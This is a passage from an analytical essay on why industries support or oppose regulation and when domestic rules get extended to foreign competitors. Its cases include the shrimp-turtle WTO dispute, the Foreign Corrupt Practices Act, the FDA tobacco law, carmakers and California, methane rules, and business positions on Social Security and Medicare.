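India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose appeals body ruled in October 1998. It accepted that a country may restrict imports to protect an endangered species and that Section 609 served a legitimate purpose, but found that the United States had applied the law unfairly. The United States had given Caribbean countries technical help and more time to adapt, but had not offered the Asian countries the same. It had required other countries to copy the American program instead of accepting programs that worked equally well. It had also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries when the shrimp had been caught with the devices.

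Protesters dressed as turtles marched against this decision in Seattle in 1999, although it left the law standing. The State Department changed how it applied the law. It agreed to certify comparably effective programs, opened serious negotiations with countries around the Indian Ocean, and let in shrimp from uncertified countries if the boats that caught it had used the devices. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the appeals body ruled that the ban could stay.

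American shrimpers and turtle campaigners both disliked the exception for individual shipments. In a brief supporting the campaigners, the Georgia Shrimp Association complained that foreign fleets could equip only the boats that served American customers, while every American trawler had to carry a device. A dissent to the Federal Circuit's later order in *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans* (2002) quotes the brief. The campaigners objected that a turtle that escaped one boat might drown in the next boat's net. The campaigners lost the case, and the exception remained in place.

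### What changed in foreign fleets

Fourteen of the first 16 countries the law covered did not meet its requirements. By 1995 the United States had certified 11 Caribbean countries, and by 2000 every country exporting shrimp to it was certified except Brazil and Australia. Many governments changed their rules, but it is harder to say how many turtles this saved, because a country can require a device without checking that anyone uses it, and some countries qualified because they fish in cold water or by hand.

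The ban put more pressure on some exporting countries than on others. Pakistan told the WTO that the value of its shrimp exports to the United States had fallen by about 65 percent, and Malaysia reported a fall of 38 percent. But the United States had bought only 5.6 percent of Malaysia's shrimp exports in 1995, so Malaysia lost about 2 percent of its total. That may be why it was able to keep contesting the ban. Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the effect on India was negligible.

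The exception for shipments can bring in countries that would otherwise do nothing. In a made-up example, a country catches 100 million pounds of shrimp a year, the devices cost its boats 5 cents per pound, and American buyers pay 50 cents per pound more than anyone else. Equipping the whole fleet costs $5 million, which is worthwhile only if the country sells more than 10 million pounds to Americans. If it sells them 6 million pounds, it would gain only $3 million and would refuse to equip the fleet. If it can equip only the boats that serve American buyers, it pays $300,000 and accepts. The risk is that a larger exporter will remove devices from the rest of its fleet, though in 2000 the trade court found that no country with a national program had yet done this.

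American shrimpers still press the government to enforce the law against foreign competitors. In 2024 the National Fisherman's *Shrimpers demands action on turtle conservation standards* reported that two of their associations had asked the State Department to suspend the certifications of Peru and Guatemala. The department suspended Peru's from June 2025 because the country's turtle protection program was no longer comparable to the American one. The Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026) counts 42 certified countries plus Hong Kong, and says that better enforcement is improving fishing practices abroad. The alliance was one of the two associations that requested the suspensions, so it has an interest in reporting that enforcement works.

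The law has done less for the shrimpers' sales. Farmed shrimp can enter from any country because farming them doesn't endanger turtles, and they now make up most US shrimp imports. Wild-caught imports were only 59.6 million pounds in 2025.

Some shrimpers have also opposed the rule at home. For decades, boats using skimmer trawls, common in Louisiana, could limit how long they towed their nets instead of fitting a device. In 2019 the government required devices on the larger boats, and the Louisiana Shrimp Association sued. It lost in a federal appeals court in August 2026. The court noted that in some years fewer than 35 percent of the tows officials observed met the time limits, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Protects Imperiled Sea Turtles from Drowning in Fishing Nets* (2026).

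### Bribery, where firms could also hope for relief

The American ban on bribing foreign officials, though not a safety rule, shows what happens when a regulated industry has a real chance of weakening the rule at home. In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad, and in 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Other governments did not follow, and Germany even let companies claim foreign bribes as tax deductions. The economist James Hines later found an unusual decline in American business in bribery-prone countries after 1977, though other researchers found little effect.

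Exporters first asked Congress to loosen the law. The Senate voted to narrow it in 1981, but the House did not act. In 1988 Congress gave companies some of what they wanted by making it harder to hold them responsible for bribes paid by their agents. In the same legislation, Congress told the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The result was a 1997 convention that requires countries that join to make foreign bribery a crime. Anti-corruption campaigners, including the newly founded Transparency International, had also pushed for it.

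A company regulated at home can seek to repeal the rule or extend it to foreign competitors. Suppose it earns $100 million with no rule, $70 million when the rule binds only its own country's firms, and $90 million when the rule binds everyone. Repeal would gain it $30 million and extension $20 million. If a campaign for repeal succeeds with probability r and one for extension with probability e, extension has the higher expected gain only when 20e > 30r, meaning it is more than one and a half times as likely to succeed. Campaigners who support the rule lower r by fighting repeal and raise e by helping with extension. Extension looked more promising after the House blocked the 1981 bill.

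Even after rules are extended abroad, firms may return to lobbying for weaker ones at home. Many members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention rarely prosecute anyone, and China and India never joined. The political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that countries were about 20 times as likely to enforce their own bribery laws if American prosecutors had already pursued one of their companies. Some of the pressure on foreign firms therefore depended on American enforcement, which American companies also disliked. In 2010 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Congress to narrow the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act again.

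In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days. The order's stated reason was that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. It isn't clear that companies had lobbied for the pause, and they could not rely on it much, because the law remained in force and a later administration could still prosecute. In June the department resumed enforcement under new guidelines, which require prosecutors to consider whether a bribe cost an identifiable American company business. This makes foreign competitors more attractive targets, so after first easing enforcement for American companies, the administration also extended the rules to their foreign rivals to some extent.

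### Vapes that nobody authorized

The American rule on vapes already covers foreign products, and the companies that obey it want the government to enforce it. To sell an e-cigarette in the United States, a company needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must show that the product is "appropriate for the protection of public health". By July 2025 the FDA had authorized 39 products, all tobacco or menthol flavored. Most belonged to large companies: Juul, Altria (through its subsidiary NJOY) and Reynolds (owned by British American Tobacco). Meanwhile, shops sold thousands of unauthorized disposable vapes, mostly made in China and often in fruit and candy flavors. The tobacco companies estimated that these made up more than half of the market.

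In 2023 Reynolds petitioned the FDA to act against disposable vapes, and NJOY sued 34 manufacturers, distributors and retailers. Reynolds and Altria also backed state laws that let shops sell only vapes on an official list, which added state enforcement to the FDA's.

Health groups wanted action too, because the brand teenagers reported using most in 2024 was Elf Bar, an unauthorized Chinese disposable. But they were uneasy allies of companies that also sell cigarettes. Some vapers and harm-reduction advocates oppose the crackdown, arguing that it removes products that help adults quit smoking and so protects cigarette sales. They have a point about the companies' incentives, but whether the crackdown harms health depends on how many people go back to cigarettes and how many teenagers never start.

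Enforcement increased in 2025. In September the government announced the seizure of 4.7 million unauthorized vapes in Chicago, worth $86.5 million, the largest operation of its kind. Importers had disguised the contents of many of the shipments. Reynolds was also challenging the FDA's refusal to authorize some of its menthol vapes, and in June the Supreme Court let it pursue that case in a court it expected to be sympathetic. Later that year British American Tobacco announced a trial launch in three states of Vuse One, a disposable vape that the FDA had not authorized. A company that has paid to comply will press for enforcement, but if enforcement is too slow, it may adopt the practices it complained about.

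### When the threat works

A foreign government that needs the American market must also believe it could lose that market. It is more likely to believe this if American firms would profit from the ban.

Inspectors must also be able to detect violations. They can't tell by looking at a frozen shrimp whether it was caught in a net with a turtle excluder device, so officials have to rely on declarations and visits to foreign boats. Vapes are easier to check, because an inspector who opens the box can compare the brand with a list. Bribes are harder to detect than either, since both sides hide them. The international standards that some AI companies have called for would face a similar problem if they covered how a developer trains and tests its models.

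### Is this protectionism?

Trade officials have long suspected that extending domestic rules to foreign competitors is a form of protectionism. In 1991 a trade panel considered an American ban on tuna from Mexico, whose boats killed too many dolphins by American standards. According to the WTO, the panel reasoned that there would be many protectionist abuses if countries could ban imports because the exporter's environmental or health policies differed from their own. Poor countries also object because a rule that rich countries designed for their own industries may cost poor ones much more to follow.

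The usual answer is that a rule protects nobody if people can evade it through imports. This argument is strong in the case of sea turtles. American boats caught only about 8 percent of the world's shrimp, and trawlers killed an estimated 124,000 turtles a year worldwide, roughly eleven times the figure for the southeastern United States. If requiring turtle excluder devices had moved shrimping to countries without them, as many turtles might have drowned as before. The argument is also strong for vapes, because the customers the FDA is trying to protect are the ones who buy the imports.

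The case for extending a rule to foreign competitors is weaker for a rule like the cotton dust standard. If a mill closes in Carolina and another opens abroad, the American workers lose their jobs but no longer breathe the dust, so the rule has, in a narrow sense, served its purpose. Extending it would protect foreign workers, which may well be worth doing, but American mill owners would have to argue for it on those workers' behalf.

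Asking whether a firm would accept imports that meet the standard is one way to tell whether it wants equal costs or less competition. The Georgia shrimpers failed this test in 2002, when they opposed the exception for individual shipments. Their complaint about costs is plausible, but the import rule they wanted would also have kept out more of their competitors' shrimp.

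## Why do firms in one industry split over the same rule?

Firms in one industry have more trouble agreeing about domestic rules, which rarely cost every firm the same, than about making foreign competitors obey the same rules, which they can often agree on. Makers of older refrigerants and makers of newer ones took opposite sides in one lawsuit, and AI companies have taken opposite sides on some bills.

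Oster (1982), in *The Strategic Use of Regulatory Investment by Industry Sub-Groups*, treated regulation as something one group of firms can invest in to gain an advantage over another in the same industry. An early case is the English Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labor and working hours. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, cite research showing that large urban textile mills came to support the act as they switched to steam power. Their smaller competitors still ran on water power and depended more on children and long hours.

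### How big an advantage does a firm need?

A firm that can comply more cheaply than its competitors may still lose money from a rule. In 2020 the political scientist Amanda Kennard worked out how much cheaper compliance has to be. In the simplest version of Kennard's model, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they sell more of it. A rule of strictness r adds r/F to a firm's cost per unit, where F measures how well prepared the firm is. Firm 1's profit is:

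profit = (α + r × (1/F₂ − 2/F₁))² / 9

Here α reflects the size of the market. Firm 1's profit rises with r only if F₁ is more than twice F₂, which means the rule must cost firm 1 less than half as much per unit as it costs firm 2. Suppose the price is $120 minus $1 for every unit sold, and the firms have no costs other than those of the rule.

| Extra cost per unit | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
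|---|---|---|
| None | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $3 for A, $12 for B | $1,764 | $1,089 |
| $9 for A, $12 for B | $1,444 | $1,225 |

Firm A has the lower cost under both rules, but it would support only the first.

A firm needs a smaller cost advantage to gain from the rule when it has more competitors. In an industry of ten domestic firms, a firm gains if its cost is below nine-tenths of the others' average. It needs a larger advantage when foreign firms escape the rule. If the two firms in the example also faced one foreign competitor, A's cost would have to be less than a third of B's.

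Kennard tested the theory on the climate bill that the House passed in 2009, using data on 8,216 listed American companies. A company counted as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Companies were more likely to support it when more of their competitors were in places that relied on coal-fired electricity or had coal reserves. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with an increase of about 70 percent in the chance of support, relative to the usual rate. This is a correlation, and a company's address is only a rough guide to its energy costs. But both measures reflect competitors' costs, which should matter only if companies care about their relative position.

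Share prices fit this too. Manufacturers lost value on average after the House vote, but in many industries a minority gained.

A firm may not know in advance which side it should be on. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electric utility, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to use more renewable power. It then found that the requirement hurt its main competitors, which owned older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

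### Opposing, supporting or hedging

Some firms back a rule that will hurt them, and costs alone can't explain why. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) also considers how much pressure for regulation a firm perceives. Combining the two factors gives four possible strategies.

| | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Firm expects to lose from the rule | opposes it | hedges |
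| Firm expects to gain from the rule | stays out of the debate | supports it |

Hedging means the same thing as tactical acceptance. Meckling examined the model by looking at how companies behaved while the European Union was creating its market in emissions permits, and suggested that hedging was becoming more common.

American electric utilities used three of the four strategies in 2009. Exelon, which generated over 90 percent of its power from nuclear plants, supported the climate bill and expected a net gain from it equal to 36 percent of its operating income. Southern Company faced the highest compliance costs of any utility and opposed the bill. American Electric Power supported it despite getting 84 percent of its electricity from coal, as did Duke Energy, which was nearly 70 percent coal. Duke's chief executive said that when a parade forms in Washington, a company can jump in front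 of it and pretend to lead. According to Vormedal and Meckling, the two coal-heavy companies' support depended on getting most of their permits free.

The model explains this less well than it seems to. Southern and American Electric Power faced the same Congress, so they must have had different beliefs about how likely regulation was or how much they could gain by cooperating. Researchers seldom have evidence of such beliefs apart from the positions they are trying to explain.

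### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

In the late 1990s the big cigarette companies fought in court to stop the FDA from regulating tobacco, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had no power to do so. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, then spent most of the next decade asking Congress to give the FDA that power. A bill passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, and became law in June 2009. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest companies, opposed it throughout.

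The law let the FDA set standards for tobacco products, restrict their marketing and review new ones before they went on sale. The agency could not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Products on the market by February 15, 2007 were exempt from the review (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks 2009, *Compromise or Capitulation?*).

These terms suited the market leader. A Washington Examiner column, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, reported that Philip Morris sold 50.4 percent of American cigarettes in late 2008, while Reynolds sold a little over a quarter. A smaller company needs advertising and new products to win customers from a larger one, and the bill restricted both. An analyst quoted in Oneindia (2007) said competitors did not want to be "stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel," Reynolds's best-known brand. Some competitors called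 the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act."

Reynolds told CSP Daily News that it could support federal oversight if companies remained free to market to adults and develop new products. In March 2009 the two senators from North Carolina, where Reynolds has its headquarters, introduced the US Senate's *Federal Tobacco Act of 2009* (2009), which would have set up a separate tobacco agency. Lorillard worried about menthol because most of its sales came from one menthol brand, Newport. The law Congress passed that year exempted menthol from a ban on flavors but gave the FDA the power to ban it later.

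In 2005, the health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied why Philip Morris wanted regulation, using internal documents that lawsuits had forced the company to release. They concluded that it was trying to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. It also hoped that regulation would help it in court. In a 1998 memo described by the campaigner Landman, a company lawyer recommended supporting FDA regulation to preserve the principle that adults may choose to smoke. Another document from that year includes a proposal for the government to take over informing smokers about the risks. According to UCSF (2005), Philip Morris found in its own research that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

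The documents are good evidence that reputation and lawsuits mattered to Philip Morris, but they do little to rule out market share as a motive, since company lawyers have good reason not to write down a plan to hold back competitors. Reputation and lawsuits can't easily explain the split, because Reynolds and Lorillard were also being sued and distrusted by the public. The companies differed most obviously in their market positions. Philip Morris probably wanted regulation for several reasons, and its competitors probably opposed this version mainly because it would preserve Philip Morris's lead.

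The law gave Philip Morris less legal protection than the company might have hoped for. It expressly did not change smokers' rights to sue under state law, so any legal benefit had to come from juries viewing a regulated company more favorably.

Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued in August 2009 to overturn the law's limits on advertising, marketing and labeling. The government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) does not list Philip Morris among the plaintiffs. The courts upheld most of the law.

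### Did the law protect Philip Morris?

Philip Morris kept about half of the cigarette market through the 2010s, then slipped to around 46 percent by the middle of the 2020s. Its share would probably have been stable without the law, because it had held about half of the market since the late 1990s and a 1998 settlement with the states had already ended billboards and most sponsorship. The stable years therefore do little to confirm its competitors' warnings. The biggest change among those competitors came in 2015, when Reynolds bought Lorillard. Philip Morris's later decline seems to owe more to smokers switching to cheaper brands.

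The law also couldn't stop people from switching to vapes, which the FDA did not regulate as tobacco products until 2016. In 2018 Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, the leading vape maker, and lost nearly all of that money.

The law's effect on health is also hard to isolate. Smoking among American adults fell from about 21 percent in 2009 to about 11 percent in 2023, but it had already been falling for decades, and Congress raised the federal tax by 62 cents a pack two months before it passed the law. Two of the law's more promising powers have achieved little. Lawsuits by Reynolds and others kept graphic warnings off cigarette packs for more than fifteen years, and the government withdrew a proposed ban on menthol in January 2025.

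### Carmakers and California

The car industry did not divide along the fairly clear lines seen in tobacco, where the market leader was on one side and its challengers were on the other. In 2018 the Trump administration moved to relax President Obama's fuel-economy standards, which aimed for 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025, and to take away California's power to set its own. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW broke with the rest of the industry and agreed with California to keep improving their cars nationwide through 2026, a little more slowly than Obama's rules required. General Motors, Toyota, Fiat Chrysler, Hyundai and Nissan took the federal government's side in court.

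If compliance costs explained this, the companies with efficient cars should have sided with California. The table uses figures that Vormedal and Meckling give for the average fuel economy each company had reached by 2021. (These are lower than the official targets partly because the targets rely on laboratory tests and credits.)

| Sided with California | Miles per gallon | Sided with the federal government | Miles per gallon |
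|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 29.0 | Nissan | 29.2 |
| BMW | 26.2 | Hyundai | 29.0 |
| Volkswagen | 25.9 | Toyota | 26.1 |
| Ford | 22.7 | General Motors | 21.6 |
| | | Fiat Chrysler | 21.0 |

The averages for the two groups are nearly the same, at about 26.0 and 25.4. A prediction that the three companies with the least fuel-efficient cars would back the federal government and the other six would back California would have been correct for five of the nine companies.

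Vormedal and Meckling suggest that Toyota, Hyundai and Nissan gave in to pressure from the president's office because they feared trade sanctions on the vehicles and parts they imported. This is plausible, but Honda, BMW and Volkswagen imported vehicles and parts too. Volkswagen had its own reason to stay on good terms with California, whose regulators had helped expose its cheating on diesel emissions in 2015. As part of the resulting settlement, it had agreed to invest $2 billion in charging stations and other support for electric cars.

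Plans for electric cars don't explain the split either. Ford and Volkswagen were investing heavily in them, but so was General Motors, which had proposed a national sales requirement for them in 2018. Reaching an agreement with California also carried a legal risk. Soon afterward, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the four companies, which it closed in early 2020 without bringing charges.

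General Motors left the federal side within weeks of the 2020 election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed in early 2021. Stellantis, formed by a merger that included Fiat Chrysler, signed its own agreement with California in 2024. Carmakers' positions changed again after President Trump returned to office. In May 2025 General Motors urged its employees to lobby senators against California's electric car rule, which Congress and the president revoked the next month. In December Ford's chief executive joined Trump at the White House for the announcement of a plan to lower the 2031 target from about 50 miles per gallon to 34.5. The EPA went further in February 2026 and abolished its greenhouse gas limits for cars. Tesla, which makes only electric cars and had earned billions by selling credits to other carmakers, had asked the agency to keep the limits.

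Ford's change of position makes more sense given that the rule had also changed. The 2019 agreement called for steady improvement, which a company could achieve partly with better gasoline engines and hybrids. California's later rule would have required zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids to make up 35 percent of sales in the 2026 model year, and Ford was losing about $5 billion a year on its electric cars. In December 2025, Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges, mostly from scaling back its electric car plans.

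### When companies hide their disagreement

Companies' public positions can also be misleading, because companies may keep quiet to stay on good terms with their industry. Drahos studied this in *Breaking ranks*, using 71 confidential interviews and thousands of pages of internal documents about a federal rule on leaks of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, from new oil and gas facilities.

When the Obama administration wrote the rule, more than 30 companies publicly opposed it or asked for a weaker one. None supported it publicly, though a few did in private. An executive told Drahos that many in the industry regarded companies that broke ranks as "heretics," and such companies could lose the influence in trade associations that they needed for other issues. Companies also feared that any sign of support would lead to more regulation than they wanted.

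After Trump moved to repeal the rule, 12 companies, beginning with ExxonMobil, supported federal regulation. Finding and fixing leaks had become cheaper, and one executive described the cost as "real but not material." Several large companies had already acted under pressure from investors. Some wanted a single rule instead of several state ones, and they worried that careless producers were damaging the reputation of natural gas. When President Biden set out to restore the rule in 2021, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, also supported federal regulation. Within about seven years, the industry had gone from opposing the rule together, to being divided, to largely supporting federal regulation. Drahos notes that the companies backed some form of regulation, but that it is unclear how strict a rule they would have accepted.

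### What predicts a firm's side?

The best-supported explanation is that firms split according to how their compliance costs compare with their competitors'. Kennard's data cover thousands of firms, and the utilities at the two extremes of relative cost behaved as the theory predicts. The theory works less well for firms in the middle and, as the carmakers show, when a government can punish a company in other ways.

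A firm's products often determine those costs, so the two are hard to separate. ExxonMobil, for example, supported a moderate carbon tax after a decade in which its gas production rose by 9 percent and its oil production fell by 13 percent. A carbon tax would hurt coal, which competes with gas in power stations, far more than gas. Tesla and Lorillard also took the sides one would expect from their products. There are many such cases, but researchers tend to pick them because they fit the pattern.

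There is less evidence about customers. Vormedal and Meckling mention that European food retailers switched to supporting import restrictions on genetically modified food in the 1990s, when shoppers turned against it. A retailer that deals with the public daily may well react sooner than a company that sells to other businesses, but one example isn't enough to establish this.

Philip Morris clearly cared about its exposure to lawsuits, but that exposure did not distinguish it from its competitors. Exposure should better predict which side a firm takes when only some firms are being sued.

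The main evidence on owners' influence comes from Drahos's interviews, including ten with investors and their organizations. Investors have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but company and trade association officials described the same pressure. The influence of leaders is even harder to assess. *Heterogeneity and change in environmental strategy*, a study of carmakers' responses to climate change, argues that strategy depends on a company's expectations and assumptions as well as its capabilities. This could explain some of the odd cases of 2019. But an unexpected decision is too easy to attribute to a company's beliefs afterwards, so the claim needs evidence that the company held those beliefs before the decision.

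### What lawmakers gain and lose from a split

Lawmakers have to rely on a united industry for much of what they know about costs, but when firms disagree, lawmakers can check one firm's claims against another's. Because four carmakers were willing to keep improving, the others had a harder time arguing that the standards were impossible. Firms that oppose a rule can be just as useful to lawmakers. Reynolds had selfish reasons to complain that the tobacco bill protected Philip Morris, but it was right that the bill made it harder to introduce new products, including any that might be less harmful.

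A divided industry also gives a rule's supporters allies, who may expect to influence the text. The 2009 climate bill was modeled on a draft by a coalition that included Duke, BP and Shell, and it gave polluters many free permits. SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, a wiki page and so a weak source, reports that Altria's lobbyists handed out summaries of the tobacco bill before it was introduced.

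In Kennard's model, lawmakers who reduce the worse-prepared firm's costs can end up with a weaker rule than if they had given no help. The help weakens that firm's opposition, but it also reduces the better-prepared firm's advantage and so its reason to lobby for the rule.

Whether it is worth weakening a bill to gain an ally depends on how much good each version would do and how likely each is to pass. Suppose a strict bill would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and has a 20 percent chance of passing, while the version the ally supports would prevent 500 and has a 60 percent chance. The ally's version is better, with an expected 300 deaths prevented a year against 200, assuming that passing it has no effect on later bills.

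Glantz and colleagues argue that compromises with tobacco companies have had such effects. A 1965 law put warning labels on cigarette packs, which health campaigners wanted, but it also barred states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising, and Congress did not lift that ban until 2009. Glantz and colleagues thought the 2009 law had a similar flaw. Its supporters had negotiated the main terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power, and did not ask for more after the 2008 election. Congress had also acted before without a tobacco company's help, when it banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on most others soon afterwards, despite the industry's vehement opposition.

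## How can lasting support be told apart from tactical acceptance?

A safety law needs political support long after it passes, because officials have to enforce it and legislators have to fund and update it. A firm that accepted a rule only to avoid a stricter one has little reason to help once the stricter one becomes unlikely. The appliance makers, for example, turned against new efficiency standards once Congress became friendlier to the industry. Legislators who recognize tactical acceptance early have a reason to write deadlines and funding into the law while a stricter rule is still a threat.

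The best-documented dispute about how to recognize it concerns pensions, not safety.

### Did employers want Social Security?

The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions financed by a payroll tax and pushed the states to set up unemployment insurance. A few prominent executives supported it, and by the 1950s the main business groups had accepted it.

The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks the New Deal reformers planned for business support to grow after the vote. In *Arranged Alliance*, he argues that many employers resented "chiselers," competitors who undercut them by treating workers badly, and that social insurance would raise those competitors' costs. New Deal politicians saw scattered business support before the vote as a sign that more would follow. In *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004), Swenson adds that these politicians relied on capitalists for campaign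 money and lacked the backing of a labor movement as strong as Europe's.

In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) argue that a group's stated position may show only what it thinks it can get, which they call the "problem of preferences." Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on the Social Security bill, estimated that about 5 percent of employers favored anything like it. In October 1934 Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), told a group of employers that a business council advising the government was inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in." He asked them not to repeat this. Employers made three visible attempts to change the bill, including one to exempt companies with their own pension plans, and all three failed.

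Few companies could have gained from the payroll tax in the way Swenson describes. Outside the railroads, private pension plans probably covered no more than 5 percent of the workforce, and most plans let the company withhold the pension. Companies later began counting public pensions toward the pensions they had promised. A company that had promised a worker $60 a month could subtract a public pension of, say, $25 and pay only $35. As more companies did this, more of them favored higher public pensions. Hacker and Pierson conclude that the law changed what employers wanted, so their support in 1950 is weak evidence of what they had wanted in 1935.

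Hacker and Pierson have the better evidence on how the law passed, especially Lund's remarks, which he had no reason to invent. Swenson's claim about what the reformers expected is harder to settle. Edwin Witte, the bill's chief architect, warned that violent opposition from either employers or unions would probably "mean trouble hereafter," but in the same statement he said that Congress would very probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not." The reformers may have hoped for employers' support later without needing it at the time. The sociologist G. William Domhoff argues from archival sources that the executives who supported the law were not minor figures, but even if he is right, they may not have been representative of employers.

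### Reading a stated position

Korpi (2006), in *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, divides employers into protagonists, consenters and antagonists. Consenters are the hardest to identify because they can sound like protagonists in public.

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, shows how easily a researcher can mistake tactical acceptance for lasting support. Before Congress created Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, in 1965, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could "strongly" support what became a major part of it. The Council of State Chambers of Commerce said that old people who could not reasonably pay for medical care should get it. But Broockman found from recorded phone calls, minutes of closed committee sessions and the business groups' own papers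 that none of the groups truly wanted the program. They backed narrower alternatives, such as help for those who could not pay, as the program became likely to pass. Broockman advises comparing what an organization says at different times and to different audiences. If its position changes with the bill's chances of passing, it is probably strategic.

Swenson (2018) argues in *Misrepresented Interests* that official positions can also make companies look more opposed to reform than they are. He argues that the national associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members, and that many large corporations really did want Medicare. He adds that fear of a worse alternative could not explain business support, because nobody was considering anything worse than Medicare. This is a good objection to one version of the tactical explanation, but Broockman's version doesn't need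 a worse alternative, since the groups he studied were trying to replace Medicare with something smaller. Both may be right, because Broockman is mostly describing associations and Swenson is mostly describing companies.

### Five things to check

The first test is timing. Support that comes before any credible threat is hard to explain as tactics. Suppose a rule has 100 lasting and 100 tactical corporate supporters, and that 40 of the lasting ones but only 10 of the tactical ones spoke up before the threat appeared. A firm that spoke early then has an 80 percent chance of being a lasting supporter (40 out of 50). A firm that spoke late has a 40 percent chance (60 out of 150), not far below the 50 percent we started with, so late support is only weak evidence of tactics. Timing can mislead because a firm may see a threat coming before outsiders do, or may change its mind late for a good reason,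 such as the discovery of the ozone hole.

The wording a firm asks for often reveals more than its endorsement. Witte noticed that business representatives expressed vague support for Social Security, then attacked the "details" and asked Congress to delay the bill or break it up. He thought they were trying to defeat it. A spokesman for trade publishers told senators that industry was favorable toward the law's aims and would appreciate "very slow action." But a firm that expects to live under a law also has good reason to fix badly drafted details. Whether the firm backs the bill after getting its amendments is useful evidence, though not conclusive. Broockman notes that many drug companies supported the 2010 health care law in return for concessions but still seem to have preferred no law.

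Support is also more believable if the rule would cost the firm money now. *Who opposes climate regulation?* (2018), a study of Europe's emissions trading system, argues that when governments introduce a policy gradually, firms' support may rise at first and turn to opposition as the policy gets stricter. European industries received free emissions permits on the grounds that they might otherwise move abroad. The new border charge on imports is meant to replace that protection, but *Climate hypocrisy* (2025), by Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that wants the free permits phased out, reports that industries are pressing to keep the permits too. Cost is not conclusive, though, because a firm may profit from an expensive rule that costs its competitors more, and a firm that already meets a standard may sincerely want everyone else to meet it.

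If a firm's support is lasting, its trade associations and political spending should match its statements. A company that praises a bill while its association fights it is at least helping to fund the opposition. But an association may follow its most hostile members, and the oil executives who feared being called "heretics" over methane show why a company might stay in one that does. Campaign donations are also ambiguous. Broockman points out that corporate political committees give more to whichever party controls Congress, probably to buy access. Spending for or against a single ballot measure is much easier to interpret.

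The most convincing evidence is what a firm does after the threat recedes, but it comes too late to help the legislators who wrote the law. Swenson (2004), in *Yes, and Comparative Analysis Too*, gives the example of Henry Axel Bueck, who ran Germany's most powerful industrial association. Bueck supported the social insurance laws of the 1880s and still praised them two decades later, although he had correctly predicted that they would not win workers away from socialism. So his support didn't depend on that political benefit. But by then German companies had spent twenty years adapting to the laws, and a firm can come to value a law it first accepted for tactical reasons.

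### Oil companies and the carbon price

In January 2007, BP's American subsidiary helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups. The coalition asked Congress for mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, with tradable permits, that would cut emissions by 60–80 percent by 2050. ConocoPhillips and Shell joined that spring. *Corporate Policy Preferences in the EU and the US* notes that American companies had previously promoted voluntary commitments, and that many people saw the launch as a major change.

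The timing of BP's support suggests that it was lasting. Its chief executive, John Browne, called for action on climate change in 1997, and in 2000, when Congress had no intention of limiting emissions, the company was trading emissions permits among its own divisions. ConocoPhillips joined the partnership in April 2007, after the Democrats had won control of Congress and in the same month that the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, criticizes earlier research for assuming that companies preferred a permit market to no regulation at all. Many may have preferred it only to regulation by the EPA.

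The companies' support weakened when they saw who would pay. The bill that the House passed in June 2009 drew on the partnership's own draft, but it gave oil refiners only about 2 percent of the permits, while the electricity industry got about a third. Fuel suppliers would also have needed permits for the carbon dioxide from their customers' cars. In February 2010 BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership, and ConocoPhillips complained that the bills penalized American refineries. Four weeks earlier, the Democrats had lost the sixtieth Senate seat they needed to overcome a filibuster, so the two companies may have left because they objected to the text, because a law had become less likely, or both. Shell stayed. All three companies kept negotiating with senators that spring over a version that would charge fuel suppliers a fee instead, which suggests that they had not simply given up on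 legislation.

All three companies paid dues to a trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, that opposed the House bill throughout. In August 2009 the institute asked its members to send employees to rallies against the bill. Shell said it would not take part. The institute also sued over the EPA's greenhouse gas rules, the main alternative to a new law.

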